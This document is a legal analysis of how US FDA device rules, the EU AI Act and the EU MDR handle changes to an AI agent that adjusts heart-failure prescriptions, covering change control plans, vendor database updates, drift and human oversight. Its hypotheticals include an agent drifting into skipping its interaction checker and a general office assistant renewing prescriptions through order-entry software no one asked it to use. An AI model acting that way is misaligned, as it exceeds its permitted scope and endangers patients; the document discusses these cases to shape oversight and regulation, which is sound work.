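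When the FDA grants De Novo classification to a device that has no predicate, it can attach "special controls", which are requirements for every device of that type. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, FDA official Paulsen (2024) said that generative AI products may need De Novo classification because their technology can raise new safety questions. Paulsen added that the special controls could include a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The first prescribing agent might well need De Novo classification too, unless the FDA considers its risk high enough for premarket approval.

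A device's route to market determines which later changes need a new submission. For a device cleared through 510(k), the manufacturer must submit again before making a change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The same rule generally applies after De Novo classification. The rule is stricter after premarket approval, when any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the application, with some exceptions.

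If the manufacturer decides that a change to a 510(k) device falls below the threshold, it records the change in its own quality system and need not submit it to the FDA. (Makers of devices with premarket approval report such changes periodically.) This relies on the manufacturer recognising which changes matter, which is difficult with agents. Even a change as small as renaming one input field in a dose calculator could matter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a tool lost most of its calls when a field had a misleading name. A manufacturer that judged importance by the amount of code altered would miss this effect.

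### How the PCCP became law

The ordinary rule is also a poor fit for machine learning, because a developer who retrains a model every few months might need a new submission each time. To avoid this, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in an April 2019 discussion paper. The plan would list future changes for the agency to review with the original application.

In December 2022, Congress gave predetermined change control plans a statutory basis by adding section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the section, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. Paulsen noted that the section covers all devices, not only those with AI, and took effect without further rules.

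The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, the final text differs little from the draft, except that it covers AI generally and not just machine learning. It also has a new section on version control, as Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. The reissued version still covers the contents of a plan, how the FDA reviews it under each route, and when a modification still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

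Other countries may follow the United States in adopting predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has completed a document on how regulators can adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices in the United States do not yet use them.

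### What a plan contains

A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For example, the maker of the heart-failure agent might want permission to replace its dose calculator in future.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the resulting characteristics and performance of the device. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. "We may add tools as needed" would almost certainly be too vague. A better entry would say that the manufacturer may replace the calculator with another that accepts the same inputs, covers the same range of kidney function and returns doses in the same units. Such an entry has a reasonable basis because the FDA's list of suitable changes includes updates to compatible software.

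The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. For the calculator, the manufacturer might require that the agent never omit the calculation in 300 simulated dose reviews and that its doses agree with those chosen by pharmacists at a minimum rate. If the new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version.

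The FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing with the original guards against a slow decline in accuracy. If each replacement were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the version before it, five replacements could lower accuracy by five points even though each one passed.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, explains how one change affects another and describes the effect of making them all. This takes more work when several tools can change. If each of the agent's four tools has one possible replacement, there are 2^4 = 16 versions of the agent, including the original. Assessing each replacement alone and then all four together covers five of the 15 altered versions. The other ten contain two or three replacements, and the manufacturer would have to test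 those versions or argue from what it knows about how the tools interact.

The FDA authorises the plan as part of the device. If the manufacturer cannot resolve problems the FDA finds with the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without it. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer cannot start with a narrow plan and later widen it on its own.

### What a plan cannot do

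By law, changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA also generally expects the device to stay within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which it is authorised, though it allows some exceptions, such as specifying use with an additional device or component. The heart-failure agent's maker could use a plan to give the agent a better calculator, but not to extend it to treating diabetes.

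The guidance gives six hypothetical examples. The one closest to a change of tools involves software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two new phones, finds performance equivalent to the original and adds them without a new submission. It must make a new submission before using a thermographic camera, which the plan does not mention, or offering the software directly to patients.

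A manufacturer has to follow the plan's protocol as well as list the change. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA requires a new submission even though the plan covered the change. A device altered in breach of its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

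Plans may also cover changes that software makes automatically. The FDA says it will consider such plans, but it acknowledges that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits, or "guardrails", on what the software may alter. Paulsen added that the agency would look at how specific the planned changes can be and how the manufacturer will monitor performance across sites. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

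A manufacturer can plan different adaptations for particular hospitals or even individual patients if it explains which local conditions justify them and how often they will occur. In the ventilator example, the retrained model is installed only at the sites that need it. For the heart-failure agent, a hospital's own list of approved drugs might be a local condition that justifies an adaptation.

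A separate rule limits how far a series of changes to one device can shift the baseline for others. Another manufacturer that wants to use the heart-failure agent as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one altered under the plan. An altered version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

### Is choosing a tool a change to the device?

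None of the FDA's six examples involves an AI system that selects other software. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). For now, a manufacturer has to apply existing texts that do not clearly cover what happens when an agent calls the interaction checker for one patient but not the next, or when the vendor of the interaction database removes a warning.

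There is a good case that selecting a tool is part of the device's normal operation, not a modification. The ventilator software recommends different settings for different patients, and nobody regards each recommendation as a modification. The 510(k) regulation gives changes in design, material and manufacturing process as examples of modifications, and selecting a tool changes none of these. A protocol that requires testing before release also makes no sense for a decision that takes a second and affects one patient. But if tool selection is part of the original device, the premarket evidence has to support the whole range of selections the agent can make, and the manufacturer cannot postpone that work by putting it in a PCCP.

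It can also be argued that an agent's tool selections are modifications, because section 515C covers "planned changes that may be made to the device" and does not say who or what makes them. The FDA already accepts that software can modify a device automatically, continuously and differently for each patient. An agent that assembles its own combination of tools for every patient could look much like that. This reading would also have advantages, since the manufacturer would have to define guardrails in advance and the FDA could set performance requirements under the plan.

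The view that tool selection is ordinary operation seems stronger for most runs. The automatic changes the FDA describes alter the AI model, and the alteration remains for the next patient, whereas skipping the interaction checker in one run does not change the device for the next. The view is weaker if the agent stores a note that steers its later selections, or loads a new tool from a server and keeps it, because the device has then changed for the next patient. Those cases resemble the automatic modifications in the guidance, and a manufacturer would do well to include them in a plan or prevent them.

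The vendor's update raises the question of who made the change. A manufacturer could argue that it altered nothing and so has nothing to submit. It could add that a revision it did not know about is hardly a "planned" change, and that it could not have followed a protocol that requires testing first. On this view, the update is a matter for post-market surveillance. Oddly, the vendor could then delete the warning about spironolactone and trimethoprim without any review, even though the manufacturer would probably need a new submission to do the same.

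However, the legal definition of a device includes its components, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the bought-in software it uses. If the interaction database is a component, a change to the database is a change to the device, no matter who makes the change. The FDA has also accepted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for content that the manufacturer does not control. Laboratories test bacteria against antibiotics and use published thresholds, called breakpoints, to decide whether a drug is likely to work. In 2023 the FDA explained how makers of these tests may use PCCPs to update their labelling when the breakpoints on an FDA website change. The agency's 2024 draft guidance on PCCPs for all types of device, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, cites this precedent. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version of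 that guidance on its priority list.

The precedent only partly supports a plan for vendor updates. When a breakpoint changes, the test maker still has to update its own product, just as the skin-lesion company tests a new phone before adding it. With a live interaction database, the agent's manufacturer has no chance to test a change before it reaches the agent. The manufacturer could create that chance by keeping its own copy of the database, testing each release under the protocol and only then switching the agent to it. Each vendor update would then be the manufacturer's own modification, and a PCCP could cover it.

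The delay is risky because the agent would miss newly discovered interactions while the manufacturer tested the release that contained them. A protocol might reduce the risk by letting new warnings through quickly and holding back only deletions and downgrades. New warnings can also do harm if they make the agent withhold a drug the patient needs, so even the fast route would require some testing.

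Section 515C could still cause trouble because it lets the FDA authorise a plan only "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". Read strictly, this condition would exclude updates that a device needs to stay safe, such as adding new drugs to an interaction database as they reach the market. The breakpoint plans suggest that the FDA reads the condition less strictly, since a laboratory test with outdated thresholds can also mislead doctors. A manufacturer could improve its position by showing that the agent stops prescribing and refers patients to a doctor once its copy of the database passes a certain age.

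## What the EU AI Act says about systems that change after assessment

The EU AI Act relies less on a formal plan than US device law does. If the provider of a high-risk system foresaw a change in the first assessment, the change does not require a second one. Whether a change requires a second assessment therefore depends on what counts as foreseeing it, which the Act does not explain. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and the heart-failure agent would not have to meet them until August 2028.

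### How an agent becomes high-risk

"Agent" is not a legal term in the Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of advice for companies, explains that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (largely the same thing as a foundation model) cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree, and point out that the definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and the possibility that a system adapts after deployment.

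An agent can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR, but only if an outside body must assess the product. Article 6(2) covers AI intended for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The heart-failure agent would fall under Article 6(1), because it is a medical device and software that changes prescriptions on its own would almost certainly need outside assessment by a notified body.

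Amendments in 2026 narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This helps the maker of an infusion pump with a chatbot that explains the menus. The change does not affect the heart-failure agent, because the agent is itself the product.

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this, a manufacturer probably could not avoid the rules by splitting the heart-failure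 agent into one program that reads records, another that calculates doses and a third that sends orders.

### What the assessment covers, and when the rules start

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission lists these as risk management, data quality, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness. For a medical device, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment, along with the provider's quality management system, rather than in a separate procedure.

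The human oversight requirement is hard to meet for an agent that acts without approval. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when the action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk. A prescription is reversible until the patient takes the drug, so the manufacturer might meet the requirement by holding each order for a few hours to give a pharmacist time to cancel it.

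The notified body must also be competent to assess agents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a list of codes that define which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". A body with experience of software that reads X-rays would presumably need this code before it could assess the heart-failure agent. For now, bodies already designated under the MDR can assess high-risk AI if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

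The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EU lawmakers signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The new dates are:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

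A system already on the market by then stays outside the high-risk rules until it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the heart-failure agent in June 2028. Adding a tool in 2029 that reads home blood-pressure monitors could well count as a significant design change and bring the whole agent under the rules. But if the vendor of the interaction database removes a warning, the agent's prescriptions may change while its design arguably stays the same. The agent could therefore behave differently every month and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include agents sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

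The Act's requirements for medical devices may become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people as well as the Act does, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. A separate proposal would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. Until any of this happens, an agent on sale in the EU still has to satisfy the MDR.

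### Two provisions on change

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It has to be a change to the AI system after it goes on the market or into service, and one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also have one of two effects: it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. In short:

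substantial modification = change after release AND unforeseen AND (compliance affected OR purpose altered)

A change is not substantial if it was foreseen, even if it is large, or if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. The definition doesn't say who has to make the change, so a revision by a database vendor could count. A US manufacturer, by contrast, can argue that it has nothing to submit because it changed nothing itself.

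The definition refers to what the provider foresaw in the assessment, so its private expectations do not count. On a loose reading, the manufacturer of the heart-failure agent could write that "the vendor updates the interaction data weekly" and argue that it had foreseen every later revision. On a stricter reading, it would have to say what kinds of revision it expects, which ones could be dangerous and how the agent would remain safe. The stricter reading seems better, because if one sentence could cover any revision, a provider could exempt its system from reassessment simply by predicting that it would change.

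Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law. According to the Blue Guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification does not affect. This may reduce the work of reassessment, but less so for an agent, since a new tool can change how often the agent calls the old ones, as the experiments on tool choice showed.

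Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption is the Act's closest equivalent to a PCCP. However, the heart-failure agent doesn't continue to learn in the usual sense, because its weights are fixed.

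Falling outside the exemption makes little difference to the agent, because Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen changes for every kind of AI system. A regulator could object that lawmakers expressly protected only systems that learn, so other systems must meet a higher standard. But it would be odd to treat a system with fixed weights more strictly than one that retrains itself. The exemption is more useful as a guide to what "foreseen" should mean, namely that the provider decided on the changes in advance and wrote them down.

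Stored memory blurs the distinction. If the agent keeps notes on a patient and prescribes differently in June because of what it recorded in March, it has learned in the everyday sense. The provider could then claim the exemption, but only if it had documented in advance how the notes may affect later prescriptions.

Both provisions build on an older test in the Blue Guide. Under that test, a software change makes a product new if it alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. The last condition fits agents poorly, because a database revision can change how an installed agent behaves without anyone supplying the hospital with anything new. Article 3(23) drops that condition, so it suits agents better than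 the Blue Guide test.

### Choosing, learning and drifting

Nannini and colleagues separate three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change while it is in use.

| Mechanism | Example in the heart-failure agent | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | It selects from its four documented tools, or retrieves a guideline passage for one patient | No, if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed this behaviour |
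| Continued learning | It updates its weights from doctors' corrections | Possibly, if the provider did not foresee and test the learning |
| Emergent drift | Its notes on past contacts gradually lead it to skip the interaction checker | Hard to say, and impossible if the provider cannot detect the drift |

On this analysis, choosing a tool from a documented catalogue is normal operation, as it is on the better reading of US law. The drawback, also shared with US law, is that the first assessment has to cover the full range of choices. The provider cannot test every sequence of tool calls, so "tested" can only mean that it tested a reasonable sample of cases and showed that certain limits always hold, for example that no order goes out without an interaction check.

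Nannini and colleagues' account of emergent drift combines changes to an agent with existing behaviour that its assessment missed. It covers agents that discover new ways of using their tools, agents whose memory shifts their behaviour over time, and agents that extend their own scope by combining tools. An agent with memory does change. But suppose an agent with fixed weights, no memory and an unchanged set of tools skips the interaction checker in its fifth month, in a way nobody has seen before. It could always have done this, and the tests missed it, which is evidence that the first assessment was too weak. Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and the agent has not changed, so this is not a substantial modification. A new assessment would help only if it tested more than the first.

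None of the three mechanisms describes a vendor that revises its database. The agent still selects from the documented catalogue, it has not learned anything, and the cause of the change is outside the agent. Whether the revision is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) would depend on whether the database is part of the AI system, whether the provider foresaw that kind of revision, and whether the agent still meets the accuracy and risk requirements afterwards. A newly added warning would probably not count as one. If the vendor downgraded the warning about spironolactone and trimethoprim, and the agent then started placing dangerous orders, compliance would clearly be affected. The provider would have a good defence only if its assessment had covered downgrades.

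The Act does give the provider a way to find out about such revisions. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The heart-failure agent's maker could use the agreement to demand notice before the vendor removes or downgrades a warning. However, the article does not explicitly require such notice, and it exempts suppliers that offer free, open-source tools to the public. Like the other high-risk rules, it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

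### Whether untraceable drift rules an agent out

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk" and say the essential requirements are already binding.

Nannini and colleagues get the timing wrong. The requirements did not yet apply when their paper appeared in April 2026, and under the Omnibus they will not apply to medical devices until more than two years later. Elsewhere in the paper, they state more carefully that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. The definition of a substantial modification has applied since February 2025, but it refers to requirements that nobody has to meet yet.

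The argument is stronger as a prediction about 2028. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, to keep logs and to allow effective human oversight. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did at the assessment cannot show that the agent still meets these requirements. It also cannot decide whether a substantial modification has taken place, since that depends on whether compliance has been affected.

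But the conclusion follows almost by definition once the drift is "untraceable", and in practice drift can be more or less traceable. If an agent went from calling the interaction checker 95% of the time to 90%, a manufacturer with about 430 test runs before the change and 430 after it would still miss the drop one time in five. If the law required a provider to detect every drift, no agent could comply, and neither could much ordinary medical software. A workable rule would have to say how large a decline the provider must be able to detect and how quickly, but neither the Act nor the paper does so.

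Nannini and colleagues also propose a remedy that includes keeping dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. Drift in an agent built this way would be traceable, so their conclusion rules out only agents without adequate records. They are more pessimistic about systems in which several agents work together, because they think there are hardly any validated methods for evaluating them.

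In one footnote, they go further than the Act, stating that providers can meet the requirements only with infrastructure that assigns a precise level of human oversight to every proposed action and records the decision. In another, they concede that the Act requires human intervention only where it is "appropriate and proportionate". For the heart-failure agent, that might mean requiring a pharmacist's approval for every increase in spironolactone but not for every guideline search.

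### New tools and the breadth of the first assessment

A system that chooses among its documented tools may be operating normally, but giving it a new tool may go beyond normal operation. Schnurr's examples of changes that could affect compliance include adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. He proposes that official guidance sort changes by where they occur, with new tools, new data sources and revised instructions treated as system-level changes, separate from changes to the model, to the safeguards or to who oversees the system. He does not claim that every new tool is a substantial modification. To count as one, the tool must also be unforeseen and affect the system's compliance or purpose.

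Schnurr's examples from recruitment show how hard it is to tell which changes are substantial. In one, a company that uses an AI system to rank applicants lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. In another, the vendor replaces the foundation model with a newer version, and prediction accuracy changes significantly. According to Schnurr, whether the replacement is substantial depends on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment.

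Providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. Suppose a hospital adds its own interaction checker to the heart-failure agent. If the manufacturer's assessment covered checkers supplied by hospitals, nothing further happens and the manufacturer remains responsible. If it didn't, and the new checker affects compliance, the hospital has made a substantial modification. Article 25(1)(b) then makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk AI system, and it must carry out a conformity assessment. Few hospitals would add a tool if they understood this. The original manufacturer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the hospital documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

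A broad first assessment spares customers that risk and lets the manufacturer update its product freely, but it has to be credible. If the manufacturer lists ten optional tools that each hospital may switch on or off, it has declared 2^10 = 1,024 possible catalogues and would need evidence that the agent is safe with all of them. A notified body could reasonably reject a long list supported by tests on three or four combinations. The incentive to assess broadly is therefore dangerous mainly where the assessor does not ask for evidence covering all the declared catalogues.

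Small changes can also add up. Suppose ten successive updates each lower the rate at which the agent calls the interaction checker by half a percentage point, taking it from 95% to 90%. Detecting the first drop with 80% probability would take roughly 31,000 runs before the update and 31,000 after it, and later drops would take even more. Each update would look harmless on its own, but comparing the tenth version with the original would take only 430 runs of each. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

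Overall, Schnurr favours a narrow reading, under which routine updates normally stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions. The argument has some force in medicine, where an outdated interaction database leaves a hospital worse off. It is weaker for untested updates. Schnurr describes a hospital where a routine update to one AI system degrades others that rely on its output.

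### When the agent's own actions create the purpose

So far the agent has had a medical purpose from the start, but Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that acquire a high-risk purpose later. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. Schnurr's example is a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general chatbot. The rule works here because the company clearly decided to change the purpose.

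Suppose a hospital gives its office staff a general assistant that can read email and use the hospital's software. A clerk asks it to clear the backlog of messages from heart patients. Several patients have asked for repeat prescriptions, and the assistant finds the order-entry system and renews them. The supplier did not sell a prescribing system, the hospital did not decide to deploy one, and the clerk asked only for help with messages. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because the effective purpose comes from the system's own behaviour rather than anyone's decision to use it that way. The test for substantial modification does not help either, because a general assistant has never had a conformity assessment and so there is no original version to compare it with.

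The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would close part of this gap. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the legal newsletter datalawgy, reports that under the draft, a system presented as broadly applicable has high-risk uses within its intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. The assistant's supplier could therefore be responsible if it advertised the product for "any task in your hospital".

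A supplier that has excluded medical uses everywhere, including in its marketing, would be in a better position. Article 25(2) would even free it from the duty to cooperate with a customer that turned the assistant into a high-risk system. If the assistant renews prescriptions despite the exclusion, it is still unclear who the provider is. A technical limit would work better than a written one. Nannini and colleagues recommend that developers withhold access an agent does not need, and an assistant without order-entry credentials cannot prescribe, whatever a clerk asks.

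### What the Commission has published so far

The European Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It says the AI Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for the risks of agents if necessary, and that a recent call for tenders includes work on evaluating their safety and security. It also notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the model's supplier. The maker of the heart-failure agent cannot learn from these statements whether it may replace a dose calculator.

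The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. It had not published them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and does not appear to have done so since. The Omnibus sets no deadline for them, though it does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with other product laws.

Technical standards are also late. If a provider follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Nannini and colleagues expect the boundary between anticipated adaptation and unforeseen change to come up in another standard, on logging, transparency and human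 oversight. That standard was still a working draft when they wrote.

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with worked examples that engineers can use. He suggests the guidance on software changes under the MDR as a model.

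## What the EU Medical Device Regulation says about changes, and its proposed reform

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, the MDR determines which changes to the heart-failure agent need outside approval. The MDR, which has applied since May 2021, has no counterpart to the US predetermined change control plan (PCCP) or to the AI Act's exclusion of foreseen changes. A reform now before EU lawmakers would introduce such plans. It would also remove medical devices from most of the AI Act, so the Act's test for substantial modifications might never apply to them directly.

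### How Rule 11 classifies software

The MDR has four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). Rule 11 of Annex VIII classifies software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Providing information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
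| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Spironolactone can raise potassium enough to stop the heart, so there is a good case for putting an agent that adjusts it in class III. Rule 11 refers to software that provides information for decisions, which fits the version that advises better than the version that makes the prescribing decision itself. It would be absurd if this put the prescribing version, which is more dangerous, in class I. Rule 22 may prevent that, because it puts therapeutic devices, including closed-loop systems, in class III if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment.

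According to Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*, most AI devices are in class IIa or above and therefore need a notified body.

### What the notified body assesses and which changes it must approve

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, including its procedures for design, testing and supplier control. It also checks technical documentation against the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. It examines the documentation for every class III device, but for class IIa and most of class IIb it examines only a sample.

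The regulation requires software to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. It is more workable to read "repeatability" as applying only to the clinically important steps, such as the interaction check. An agent would fail if the word meant identical runs, since the final wording of Yagubyan's runs rarely matched exactly. The manufacturer must also reduce the risks of harmful interaction between the software and its IT environment. A good assessor could use this requirement to ask at the outset what happens when the vendor of the interaction database deletes a warning.

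For a class III device, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, its performance or the conditions for its use. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. The EU threshold is lower than the US threshold for devices with 510(k) clearance, which need a new submission only if a change could "significantly" affect safety or effectiveness.

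The rule is looser for class IIa and most of class IIb, where the certificate covers the quality management system. The manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Whether it must report a change to an individual device depends largely on the notified body's procedures and its contract with the manufacturer. Two companies with similar class IIb agents could therefore have to report different changes.

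In both cases the manufacturer must report only the changes it plans. Replacing the dose calculator clearly qualifies, but a vendor's unannounced revision of its interaction data does not. The class III approval requirement is worded more broadly and does not specify who makes the change. If the notified body regards the database as part of the approved device, the manufacturer could be selling an unapproved version. It can avoid this only by knowing about revisions in advance, which is a matter for its contract with the vendor.

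A hospital can also acquire a manufacturer's duties, because Article 16 assigns them to anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that connects its own interaction checker to the agent already risks this, even though the similar rule in the AI Act does not yet apply.

### A borrowed test for software changes

The MDR does not explain how to tell whether a software change matters. The most detailed official test is in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually known as MDCG 2020-3 Rev. 1. The group consists of member state representatives and is chaired by the Commission. Its guidance is not binding.

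The group wrote the test for "legacy devices", most of which have certificates under the directives that the MDR replaced. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, but lose this right for any version with a significant change in design or intended purpose. Manufacturers and notified bodies often use the test for devices with full MDR certificates too, although it has no formal standing for them. *MDCG 2020-3*, an explainer by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, says that companies whose devices all have MDR certificates don't need to read further.

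For software, the test consists of five questions, and a single "yes" makes the change significant:

- Is there a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
- Does a closed-loop algorithm replace something the user previously had to enter?
- Is there a new user interface, medical feature, connection to other systems or way of presenting data?
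- Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

Correcting an error so that the device again meets its original specification is not a significant change, as long as the correction does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Adding a wireless connection to compatible blood glucose monitors is a significant change, because it opens a new channel to other systems. By analogy, adding a tool that lets the heart-failure agent read a home blood-pressure monitor would also be significant.

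The first four questions concern how the software is built, and an agent's behaviour can change a great deal even when the answer to all four is "no". If the manufacturer rewords the description of the interaction checker, the components, database structure and screens stay the same, and so does the algorithm unless the description counts as part of it. If the vendor deletes a warning, the contents of the database change but its structure does not. Both changes therefore have to be assessed under the fifth question, which the manufacturer cannot answer without running the agent again.

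Even a bug fix can have side effects. If the manufacturer adds an instruction to stop the agent from skipping the interaction checker, the fix arguably restores the original specification. But the instruction may also change how often the agent calls the other three tools.

The guidance also says that a change of supplier generally doesn't alter the design if the component's specifications stay the same. For an agent, whether a new supplier changes the design therefore depends on how much the specification covers. If it describes the component only as one that "returns drug interactions with a severity rating", the manufacturer could switch databases and call the design unchanged, even though the two vendors disagree about spironolactone and trimethoprim. Given Li and colleagues' results, a careful specification would also define the tool's input fields.

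Borrowing the test is also risky because a change that is not "significant" under the guidance could still affect safety or performance, in which case the manufacturer of a class III device would need approval for it. The MDCG leaves existing arrangements for notifying changes in place and advises manufacturers to consult their notified body if in doubt. The test will also have lost most of its original purpose after 31 December 2028, the last general deadline for legacy devices.

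### When a change counts under one law and not the other

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, the member states' coordinating group for the AI Act, jointly issued *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025), a set of questions and answers on how the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act apply together. Sobande (2025) noted that it came out in the same week as a revision of the MDCG's guidance on classifying software.

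Although the notified body checks the requirements of the MDR and the AI Act together, the manufacturer has to assess every change under each law separately. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains that "substantial modification" is the AI Act's own concept and does not automatically match a significant or substantial change under the MDR.

A change can therefore require approval under the MDR without requiring a new assessment under the AI Act. Suppose the first assessment under the AI Act covered a replacement dose calculator and documented how the manufacturer would test it. Installing that calculator would not be a substantial modification, because the manufacturer foresaw it. The calculator could still affect the doses, so a class III agent would need the notified body's approval before using it.

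A change may also require a new assessment under the AI Act without needing approval under the MDR. If the manufacturer stopped logging the agent's tool calls to save storage, patients would get the same prescriptions, and the change might not need MDR approval. But it could well put the agent in breach of the AI Act's record-keeping requirement, and if the first assessment did not foresee the change, the agent would need a new conformity assessment under the Act. That assessment would follow the MDR procedure, so the manufacturer would return to the same notified body.

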